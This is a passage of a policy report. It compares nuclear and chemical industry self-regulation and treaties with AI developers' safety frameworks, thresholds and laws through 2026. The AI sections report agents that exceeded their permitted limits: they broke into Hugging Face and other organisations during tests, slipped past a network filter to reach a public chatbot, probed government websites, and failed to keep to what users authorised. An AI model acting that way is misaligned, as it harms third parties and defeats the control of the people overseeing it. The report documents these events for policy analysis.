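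This is a problem for Maxwell's model, in which companies can't go back on their restraint. That assumption suits a factory that has installed expensive filters, which it is unlikely to remove, but not a promise to make steady progress, which a company can quietly neglect when legislators have moved on.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines what kind of government pressure makes companies keep such promises. It follows American plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to policing themselves under an Environmental Protection Agency policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations, and the study looks at which of these plants then improved their compliance.

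Short and Toffel found that plants were more likely to keep their promises to self-regulate when inspectors watched them and their competitors closely, but less likely if they had signed up under an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to keep their promises. A manager who signs up under threat may only want the official to go away, while one who signs up without a threat is more likely to mean it. Frequent inspections make the promise harder to neglect. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement.

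Their results make regulatory relief look risky. Innes and Sam (2008) note that companies may cut pollution voluntarily to attract fewer inspections, and Responsible Care's members did receive fewer planned inspections. If close inspection helps self-policing work, then rewarding self-policing with less inspection gradually weakens it. The plants most in need of reform also seem to be the least likely to reform themselves, as INPO found at Peach Bottom.

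The threat of legislation can even wreck a private scheme. Meyer (2012), in *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, describes an attempt to design a standard European freight container. The international container wasted space because it did not fit European pallets, so hauliers, railways and shipping companies had each developed their own, mostly incompatible, alternatives. In the mid-1990s, firms that combined road and rail transport began working on a common design through the European standards body. By May 1997 they had provisionally agreed on the basic dimensions of a long and a short container. The new design could hold up to 33 pallets, while the similar international container held 25.

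In 2003 the European Commission tried to speed things up by proposing to recognise the design as an official but voluntary standard. It hinted that further legislation might follow if the industry did not adopt the design, but refused to say what it had in mind. Rumours spread of tax incentives for containers that complied and an eventual ban on those that didn't. Companies took the threat seriously, partly because the Commission's transport department had a reputation for imposing laws on them, and the private process then began to fail.

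Meyer argues that the threat of law exposed the process to political disputes. That makes sense, because a company can ignore a voluntary standard it dislikes but has to fight one that may become compulsory. The firms that worked on the design had started without any threat, because they wanted a common container for their own business. Threats are probably more useful for cutting pollution, since much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Even so, the container case is a good counterexample to the claim that private rules always need a threat of law. The Forest Stewardship Council is another, since it began when no forest law was in prospect, although campaigners' boycotts and pickets put some of the same pressure on companies.

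### When a code prepares the way for a law

A code can also make a law easier to pass, partly because companies that already follow the code may want to impose its costs on everybody else. Innes and Sam list this as a possible motive for voluntary pollution cuts, since a firm that acts early may encourage the government to adopt tighter standards that raise its rivals' costs. American timber companies had a similar interest when they supported the 2008 ban on illegally cut wood.

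Private schemes also do practical work that officials can later use. The timber laws could draw on forest auditors' skill at tracing wood, and the training rule could draw on INPO's accreditation system. The same scheme can therefore hold back a law and later supply part of it, although it took a lawsuit to get the training rule written. Malhotra's experiments can't capture expertise that takes ten years to build up, because participants gave their opinion of regulation soon after they learned about a programme.

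## What happened to these regimes across national borders?

The nuclear and chemical industries extended their private regimes to dozens of countries, but neither regime can force a foreign company to act. Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, the reactor operators' international association had sent its members the lessons of a flood at a French plant, but Fukushima's staff set them aside. Experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had also raised concerns about Japan's regulator, but the government did not act on them. The firmest international rule in the three industries is the ban on chemical weapons, which states agreed to by treaty with the chemical industry's support. Some private bans have also worked, but the most successful relied on government help.

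### An operators' association and a treaty

Reactor operators worldwide learned from the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, as American operators had from Three Mile Island, that an accident at one plant could harm every operator. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which every company with a working nuclear power plant has joined. Its chief executive told EPRI Journal (2017) that the founders wanted operators to report serious events promptly so that others would not repeat them.

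WANO borrowed INPO's main tool, the peer review, in which teams of engineers from other members' plants visit a site and compare it with the best practice they know. WANO carried out 500 of these reviews between 1992 and about 2013, according to the journalist Dalrymple, and keeps the results confidential. It has no legal power, so it cannot fine an operator or close a reactor.

Governments made their own agreement, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in 1994. Members promise to take "appropriate steps" to keep their plants safe and to separate the regulator from any body that promotes nuclear power. Every three years each country reports on its progress, and the others question it at a meeting in Vienna. The IAEA, which organises the meetings, describes the convention as an "incentive instrument" that does not compel members to meet particular standards.

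The Convention on Nuclear Safety is public law without fixed penalties. Two years before Fukushima, Meserve (2009) wrote in *The global nuclear safety regime* that a country with a poor record had nothing to fear except criticism at the convention's review meeting. The IAEA's safety advisers had recommended outside experts as reviewers, but the convention gave the job to officials of the member states, so the critics are not independent (Čavoški 2013, *Revisiting the Convention on Nuclear Safety*). The IAEA can inspect a plant's safety only if the government invites it.

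### What they caught before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant from the electricity grid. Emergency generators started, but 41 minutes later the first of seven tsunamis arrived. The highest water reached 14 to 15 metres, and the ground around four of the six reactors was 10 metres above the sea. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for about six metres. The sea flooded the generators and switchgear, and the fuel in three reactors overheated and melted. The accident displaced more than 140,000 people.

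WANO had circulated the most useful lesson before the Fukushima accident. In 1999 a storm flooded the Blayais plant in France and disabled emergency cooling systems at two of its four reactors. WANO issued two reports on the flood, one with recommendations for every operator. Staff at Fukushima Daiichi decided that neither applied to them, because wind and river water had caused the French flood, while their plant stood on the ocean and they had already allowed for high winds. INPO's *Lessons Learned from the Nuclear Accident* (2012), a review INPO carried out with WANO at TEPCO's request, concluded that TEPCO should have asked what else could cause the same damage. TEPCO might then have considered the watertight doors that Blayais installed.

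European plants greatly improved their defences after the same flood, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank. So the information was good enough to act on, though Europeans may have paid more attention because the flood was nearby. Carnegie also found that TEPCO's preliminary simulations in 2008 had suggested a much larger tsunami than the plant could withstand, but TEPCO did not report them to the regulator until four days before the accident.

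WANO's reviewers were unlikely to find the problem, because they examined how people ran a plant, not whether its generators were in the wrong place. A month after the accident, WANO's chairman, Laurent Stricker, admitted that the industry had been overconfident and that WANO had not yet applied the lessons of earlier accidents to reactor design, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011). By October, World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO* reported, WANO maintained that Fukushima "was not a failure of WANO", though it conceded gaps in its work on emergencies, fuel storage and design. That claim was too generous, because WANO had identified the danger of flooding but could not make a member take it seriously.

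The convention's members should have had a better chance of noticing how weak Japan's regulator was. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Čavoški considers this a breach of the convention. Japan's reports to the other members stressed NISA's independence. An IAEA mission raised the problem in 2007 and recommended changes, but the government did not act on them. After the accident, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the regulator's independence "a mockery".

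There had been other warnings. TEPCO falsified a test for leaks from a reactor's containment in 1991 and 1992, while government inspectors were present, and the public did not find out until 2002. By then the ministry had known for two years about allegations that TEPCO had falsified inspection records.

At Peach Bottom, INPO had also failed to persuade an owner to act, but the NRC could shut the reactors. Japan's regulator had legal powers too, but it was a poor backstop, and no international body could do its job instead.

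### The reforms after the accident

WANO's members approved a set of reforms in Shenzhen, China, in October 2011. The reforms added emergency planning and severe accidents to peer reviews, extended the reviews to companies' head offices, and required plant reviews every four years instead of every six, with a follow-up visit halfway. Dalrymple reported that WANO's staff would grow from 170 in 2011 to nearly 400. According to a 2012 WANO presentation, members also had to act on WANO's reports about Fukushima and declare any gaps, which reviewers would then check.

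These reforms made WANO much more like INPO. In 2018, however, WANO still did not evaluate a plant's design or recommend changes to it (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018). Its reviewers did begin to assess whether operators properly managed the safety features a plant already had, Nuclear Engineering International reported. That would help a plant with badly maintained flood doors more than a plant with no flood doors.

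The other weakness is secrecy. Vladimir Asmolov, then WANO's president, argued in 2012 that it should publish its reviews. Jacques Regaldo, who became chairman the next year, refused, telling Dalrymple that people speak differently when they know their words will be public. *WANO expands scope of activities* (Kearney, 2011) reports that the reforms included sanctions for members that did not comply, but confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to know whether WANO has ever used them.

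Governments changed less. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's head, proposed random agency reviews of the world's plants, as World Nuclear News' *Cooperation for the post-Fukushima era* reported, but the action plan that member states adopted kept such reviews voluntary. When the convention's members met in August 2012 to discuss the accident, Switzerland proposed regular reviews of regulators by outside experts, and Russia wanted members to take the IAEA's safety standards into account. The members revised their review procedures and set up a working group on amendments, according to AFP's *Post-Fukushima meeting calls for more work on nuclear safety* (2012).

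Switzerland later proposed a narrower amendment that would have required members to design new plants to prevent long-term contamination of the surrounding land, and to apply the same aim to old plants. The United States and other countries opposed it. In 2015 the members adopted the aim in the Vienna Declaration, which is not legally binding.

The convention has still been useful. Before the accident, members told GAO, for its report *Nuclear Safety*, that they particularly valued the duties to create a strong regulator and to report every three years. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, the public could read the national reports online from 2017. But after Fukushima, GAO found that the IAEA did not systematically track whether countries carried out its review teams' recommendations, which was what had gone wrong in Japan. Japan abolished NISA in 2012 and created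 a new regulator, but it did so under domestic law after its own disaster.

### Why INPO has more power than WANO

INPO and WANO use similar methods, and INPO runs WANO's regional centre in Atlanta, according to INPO's *Our Partners*. INPO has more power mostly because of the conditions it operates in.

| | INPO | WANO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 26 reactor companies in one country (2011) | About 120 members around the world (2013) |
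| Who learns a plant's grade | Every member's chief executive | The plant's own chief executive, since the post-Fukushima reforms |
| Financial cost of a poor grade | Higher premiums from the owners' shared insurer | No shared insurer to raise premiums |
| Public backstop | One regulator that can close any member's plant | A different regulator in each country, some of them weak |

Public rules strengthen INPO's hold on its members, even where that hold seems wholly private. The NRC requires owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site, and only their mutual insurer, NEIL, sells it. NEIL expects its customers to belong to INPO, so the federal rule makes INPO membership close to compulsory. No comparable rule supports WANO. As late as 2017, its chief executive said he would like members' chief executives to discuss their ratings with one another, which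 INPO had required of its own members' chief executives for decades.

An accident at one reactor can hurt reactor owners in other countries. Germany decided to close all its reactors after the Fukushima accident in Japan. But WANO, the international association of reactor operators, gives careful companies fewer ways to put pressure on a careless one than INPO, its American counterpart, does.

A stronger body might lose the access that WANO has. In 2011 its engineers reviewed Iran's Bushehr plant before it started up, a visit that most Western governments could not have arranged. Meserve, a former NRC chairman, thought a single world regulator was implausible and perhaps undesirable, because people living near a plant want a regulator who answers to them. He preferred to keep national regulators and give the IAEA power to inspect plants when it chose.

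### Responsible Care outside the United States

Responsible Care spread from Canada to Australia, Europe, Asia and Latin America through national trade associations and now operates in more than 60 countries. The International Council of Chemical Associations, a federation of these bodies, coordinates it. The council launched a Global Charter at a UN conference on chemicals in Dubai in 2006 and revised it in 2014. Signatories promise to improve their safety and environmental performance, pass on good practice to suppliers and customers, and report their progress. Most of the world's largest chemical companies have signed.

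The international council expects each national association to check its own members, and sends no inspectors to factories itself. The associations' methods differ: American members hire auditors, Canadian members receive visits from teams that include outsiders and local residents, and some associations have relied mainly on companies' own assessments. In India, where the Bhopal disaster happened, the national association lets a company use the Responsible Care logo only after an audit, but most of the country's thousands of chemical firms don't have it.

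Private checking tends to be weakest where the local regulator is weak too. A country with few inspectors often has many small chemical companies that no association represents, and multinationals are the most likely to join one. Foreign ownership alone is little reassurance. A multinational can in theory bring its home standards with it, and many claim to, but Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian company that ran the Bhopal plant.

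Almost all the careful research on Responsible Care's effects concerns American plants, because the Toxics Release Inventory let researchers compare members with outsiders from the late 1980s. National associations elsewhere publish figures that show members' emissions and accident rates falling, but like the American association's figures, these have no comparison group and so can't show whether the programme caused the decline. This lack of good evidence does not mean the programme failed abroad. Canada's version had outside checks long before the American one and may well have worked better.

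The American evidence is still a reason to doubt that Responsible Care works well in countries with weak regulators. Short and Toffel found that companies in the United States needed close inspection to keep their promises. If the same is true elsewhere, the program will have the least effect in these countries, which need it most.

### The ban on chemical weapons

The chemical industry has also been subject to a much stricter international rule since 1997. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its 193 member states to develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons in any circumstances, and requires them to destroy any they have. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are among the few countries that have not ratified it.

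The ban depends on purpose, since many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make inks and dyes but can also be turned into mustard gas in one step. An ink company may use as much as its business needs, but turning even a kilogram into mustard gas for use as a weapon is illegal.

The treaty uses the quantity of a chemical to decide which plants to watch, because inspectors cannot see a company's purpose. Suppose an ink factory processes 30 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. Because this is more than one tonne, the owner must declare it to the government, which passes the declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Because it is also more than ten tonnes, the OPCW can inspect the factory with as little as 48 hours' notice. Inspectors may stay for up to four days to compare the records with the declaration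 and check that the plant is not making anything more dangerous.

The treaty also applies to companies through national law, because every member must make the banned acts a crime for anyone on its territory. Governments enforce related export rules through national law too. In 2019 a Belgian court convicted three companies of shipping chemicals to Syria and Lebanon without licences, including isopropanol, an ingredient of sarin.

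If a government breaks the Chemical Weapons Convention, the other members can suspend its rights and refer the case to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 after investigators found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine, but Russia had used its veto to protect Syria in the Security Council. The treaty is therefore weak against a government with a powerful ally. Members can also demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member state, but none ever has. The treaty has worked much better for declared stockpiles, and members had destroyed all of them, about 72,000 tonnes, by July 2023.

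### Why chemical companies supported it

American chemical companies had not always favoured such bans. In the 1920s they helped persuade the Senate not to ratify the Geneva Protocol, which forbids the use of chemical weapons in war. In the 1980s Iraq used gas against Iranian soldiers and its own Kurdish citizens, and it had bought some of the ingredients and equipment from Western firms. Chemical companies did not want the public to associate them with those attacks.

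Industry representatives from many countries backed the proposed Chemical Weapons Convention at a conference in Canberra in 1989. American manufacturers took part in trial inspections, which also let them press for rules that protected their trade secrets. The alternative to a treaty was a growing number of national export controls that differed from country to country. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Before the Senate voted in April 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million in sales a year if the United States did not join. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26.

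The ban cost these companies little, since hardly any of them made money from chemical weapons. Industries support bans most readily when they don't sell the banned product. When the Senate voted, the CMA supported international inspections while still suing to shrink the Toxics Release Inventory, a domestic disclosure program.

### Private bans

No private code in the chemical or nuclear industry has imposed a comparable ban on its own. Responsible Care requires companies to have safety procedures, and neither INPO nor WANO forbids any type of reactor. Examples from outside these two industries are more encouraging.

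Forest certification includes real prohibitions, even though governments failed to agree on a forest convention. The Forest Stewardship Council, for example, restricts replacing natural forest with plantations. In Chile, participation in certification reduced deforestation, but the rules bind only owners who want the certificate.

In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because of possible dangers to health. No law required them to stop, but researchers seem to have complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safeguards in February 1975. In 1976 the US government turned those safeguards into guidelines for the research it funded. There were few laboratories to persuade, and the pause lasted only months.

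Since 2009, a consortium of companies that make DNA to order has screened customers and orders to avoid supplying dangerous pathogens. The screening supplements the Biological Weapons Convention, a public ban that has no inspectors. Customers the consortium rejects can still try a company outside it.

The strongest counter-example is the Amazon soy moratorium. In 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign, Brazil's main soy traders agreed not to buy soy from newly cleared land in the Amazon. In the two years before the agreement, nearly 30% of soy expansion there came from clearing forest. By 2014 the share was about 1%. Unlike certification, the ban covered almost the whole market, so a farmer who cleared land had few other buyers.

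Government satellites that tracked deforestation helped the traders, as did Brazil's stricter enforcement of its forest law in the same years. Near-total coverage made the moratorium effective, but it also made the traders look like a cartel. In 2025 Brazil's competition authority moved to suspend the moratorium as a possible cartel, and Mato Grosso, the biggest soy-growing state, decided to withdraw tax breaks from companies that took part.

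## What has become of AI developers' thresholds so far?

Most of the leading AI developers have published thresholds, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had reached a serious one. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards and a limited release. Anthropic, which had removed the promise to stop from its policy, kept working. The broadest halt to training was at OpenAI in September, after incidents in which its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) acted outside their limits. California and the European Union now require developers to have written safety rules but let the companies set the thresholds.

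### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

Four more companies have joined the sixteen that signed at Seoul, and twelve of the twenty have published a safety framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

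METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six signatories that had published no safety policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. The list is undated, so it may omit policies published later. Mistral and Zhipu both release models that anyone can download, and a developer can't withdraw downloaded copies if it finds that a model is dangerous.

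Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The graders, from the non-profit SaferAI, acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field. More damagingly, they found that many commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them.

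Companies had already made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, starting in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the sixteen companies that made them. The six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, all scored at least 66%. The other ten all scored 60% or less and averaged 40.7%. Membership may have helped, since the association publishes technical reports partly to help its members comply. But its members were also among the richest companies and had signed first, which could explain the gap just as well.

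### Anthropic withdraws its promise to stop

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy relied on "if-then" promises. If a model reached a certain capability, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards. Under the May 2025 version, the company could deploy or even store a model only if the model was sufficiently far below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

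That month Anthropic first switched on its stricter safeguards, which were mainly filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It was not certain that its models had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer make a strong case that they had not. Anthropic also relaxed the accompanying security standard, so that it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that someone trying to make a weapon was more likely to trick a public model into helping than to steal one.

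In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive had told TIME it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, so reaching one had not persuaded other companies or governments to act. Second, the US government had become less interested in safety rules. Third, one company might not be able to build the safeguards for the highest levels alone, since the think tank RAND had judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

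The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do anyway from what it recommends to the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A promise to delay remains, but it depends on what competitors do:

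| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own safety at least matches theirs |
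| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table leaves out the case people worry about most, in which three companies, including Anthropic, are level and only one is careless. Anthropic's first promise doesn't apply because it has no lead, and its second doesn't apply because one competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic would therefore have no duty to delay, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too.

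*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, notes that earlier versions of the policy warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The policy has had nine versions in less than three years, five of them in 2026. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no time to object before the rules change.

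In exchange, the new policy requires more disclosure. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, have outsiders review it. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements. Another outside firm checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. These are improvements on the old version, but the reviewers can only criticise a decision to continue.

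Other developers had also left themselves room to change their commitments. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would announce any adjustment. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

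### OpenAI reaches its critical threshold

OpenAI was the first developer to put a model in its own highest danger category. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had met the critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

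OpenAI carried out part of the halt that it promises in its framework for critical models, but it did so before classing Astra as critical. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra would prove critical, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet tighter controls. Later that month it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It classed Astra as critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities. The version for everyone else refuses advanced hacking requests.

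Acting on early evidence was more careful than waiting for proof. But because OpenAI decides when a model has met the threshold, it could delay the formal designation until its safeguards were nearly ready. Outsiders can't tell whether Astra was already critical in early August.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two causes for the August measures, the evidence about Astra and an incident in July, so the threshold wasn't the only cause. In the July incident, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

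OpenAI also began to rewrite the framework itself. Constantin (2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*) reported that the company's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. The Financial Times had just reported that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the framework in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

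### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September another escape led OpenAI to pause training and testing of its most capable models. An agent had got past a network filter during a training exercise and reached a public chatbot. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of such incidents. The Associated Press emphasised other incidents from the summer, in which agents had probed US government websites.

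No capability threshold required this pause. The agent in the training exercise had shown no new level of skill that the framework defines as dangerous, but it had gone outside its permitted limits. A company that relied on thresholds alone might not have paused. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what users authorised it to do, the Wall Street Journal reported at the end of September. OpenAI gave up a launch because of its own testing, so this is one of the better pieces of evidence that internal safety standards can stop a release.

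OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes changes to the company's safety practices. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, has its strongest models try to break out of the training systems, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to customers. It also asks for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. An internal advisory group and a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation review all this.

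In July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests that it had set up wrongly. It halted outside testing of hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that Anthropic had blamed a configuration mistake rather than misaligned goals in a letter to Congress, which it later walked back.

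### Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

The other serious threshold concerns AI that accelerates its own development. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress speeds up dramatically, meaning to double the rate, and automated research is a plausible reason. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, together they produce a ninefold gain a year. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain rather than an 18-fold one.

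Anthropic had changed this definition as recently as July 2026, so that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. The change is defensible, since the company wants to detect a runaway process, but it made the threshold harder to reach.

Even so, Anthropic reached the threshold within months. In a stock-market filing of 2 November it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amendment on 10 November it said that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that in a safety document dated 9 November, Anthropic had concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible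 because the safety document concerns a single model and the amendment concerns the company's whole research programme.

METR, an outside group, found that Anthropic's models improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years, and researchers estimated that greater use of AI in research could explain about 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

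Anthropic responded to reaching this level mostly with projects. It plans to log and analyse all its critical development work, research much stronger security, test its models' alignment systematically and have outsiders review its risk reports. It had already built an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards, which it completed on 6 October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The policy also recommends that any developer at this level be able to argue that even thieves backed by the most powerful states could not misuse its models. Anthropic does not promise to meet that recommendation unilaterally.

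Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and says the decision was unrelated to safety incidents. The policy requires a delay only in the first two situations in the table above. It is unclear whether Anthropic thought either applied, so the delay may have been voluntary.

Anthropic was about to go public when it announced the determination, with trading due to start on 19 November, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. A company selling shares must tell investors about material risks and can be sued if it misleads them. Anthropic might have announced the determination anyway, but securities law gave it a strong reason to do so promptly and in plain words.

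### What prompted each step

| Date | What the developer did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards | A written threshold, as a precaution |
| August 2026 | OpenAI paused some training and tightened monitoring | A threshold and an incident together |
| September 2026 | OpenAI limited access to Astra's hacking abilities | A written threshold |
| September 2026 | OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models | Incidents |
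| September 2026 | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own tests of the model's behaviour |
| November 2026 | Anthropic declared its research threshold met | A written threshold; the company told investors first |
| By late November 2026 | Anthropic delayed new training by six weeks | Its own decision, it says, unconnected with incidents |
| December 2026 | Six companies agreed dates for audits and controls | The White House |

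Companies have mostly responded to thresholds by adding safeguards, whereas incidents have led them to stop. This is consistent with thresholds working, because a company that expects to cross a threshold can prepare, and it has no need to halt if the safeguards are ready in time. But nobody has yet seen a developer hold back a finished model for long purely because it crossed a published capability threshold.

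### Laws that require a framework

At Seoul the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Some have followed:

| Public rule | In force | What it makes binding |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
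| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, report critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Fines can reach $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident |

The European rules are the strongest, because the European Commission can examine a model directly and, if necessary, restrict it or order its withdrawal. A code of practice explains how to comply. Developers who sign it agree to define levels of risk and decide in advance which are acceptable, much as companies did at Seoul. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the EU AI Act.

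The two American laws apply in full only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The limit is meant to spare small companies, but start-ups told Lawfare that it does not fully do so. Illinois legislators have also taken up frontier AI, in SB 315. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers and given certified companies some protection from lawsuits. Such delegation would give companies a reason to look for the least demanding certifier.

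SB 53 is a clear case of hardening, because a developer that publishes a framework and ignores it now breaks the law rather than just a promise. Anthropic had hoped for this, and counts the laws in California, New York and Europe among the successes of its policy. But SB 53 leaves the content of the framework largely to the company. The more a company promises in the framework it publishes under the law, the more it can be fined for, which gives it a reason to promise less.

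Anthropic has kept its legal document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it says covers only its main measures against catastrophic risk and was never meant to satisfy every legal requirement. Calvin sees the legal version as a weaker alternative, with no binding provisions on the models a company uses internally. If he's right, the promises a court could enforce are less ambitious than those in the policy.

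Federal law could still remove some of these rules. A draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in the autumn would have overridden significant parts of state law. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since argued that a federal bill should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

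### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary scheme in which the government would examine powerful models before their release. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now owned by SpaceX). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them.

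The Accord is one page long. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent external auditor
- a committee of the board

None of these is a capability level at which a company must stop, and the Accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would help to police one another, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*. Each company will hire its own auditor. An executive at a data-storage company told MeriTalk that auditors would need to see the underlying records, including those of a company's training data and changes to its models.

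Nine weeks later, the companies were still mostly setting deadlines. At a meeting with the administration on 3 December, they agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce their process for internal controls by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have the board committees review compliance by the same date. A federal task force that Trump announced in October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time.

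One part of the Accord builds on earlier promises. In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI said they would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Amodei says Anthropic's evaluators have begun work. Thezvi welcomes this but thinks the access falls short of the promise because the companies also want to protect their trade secrets.

### Developers ask for common limits

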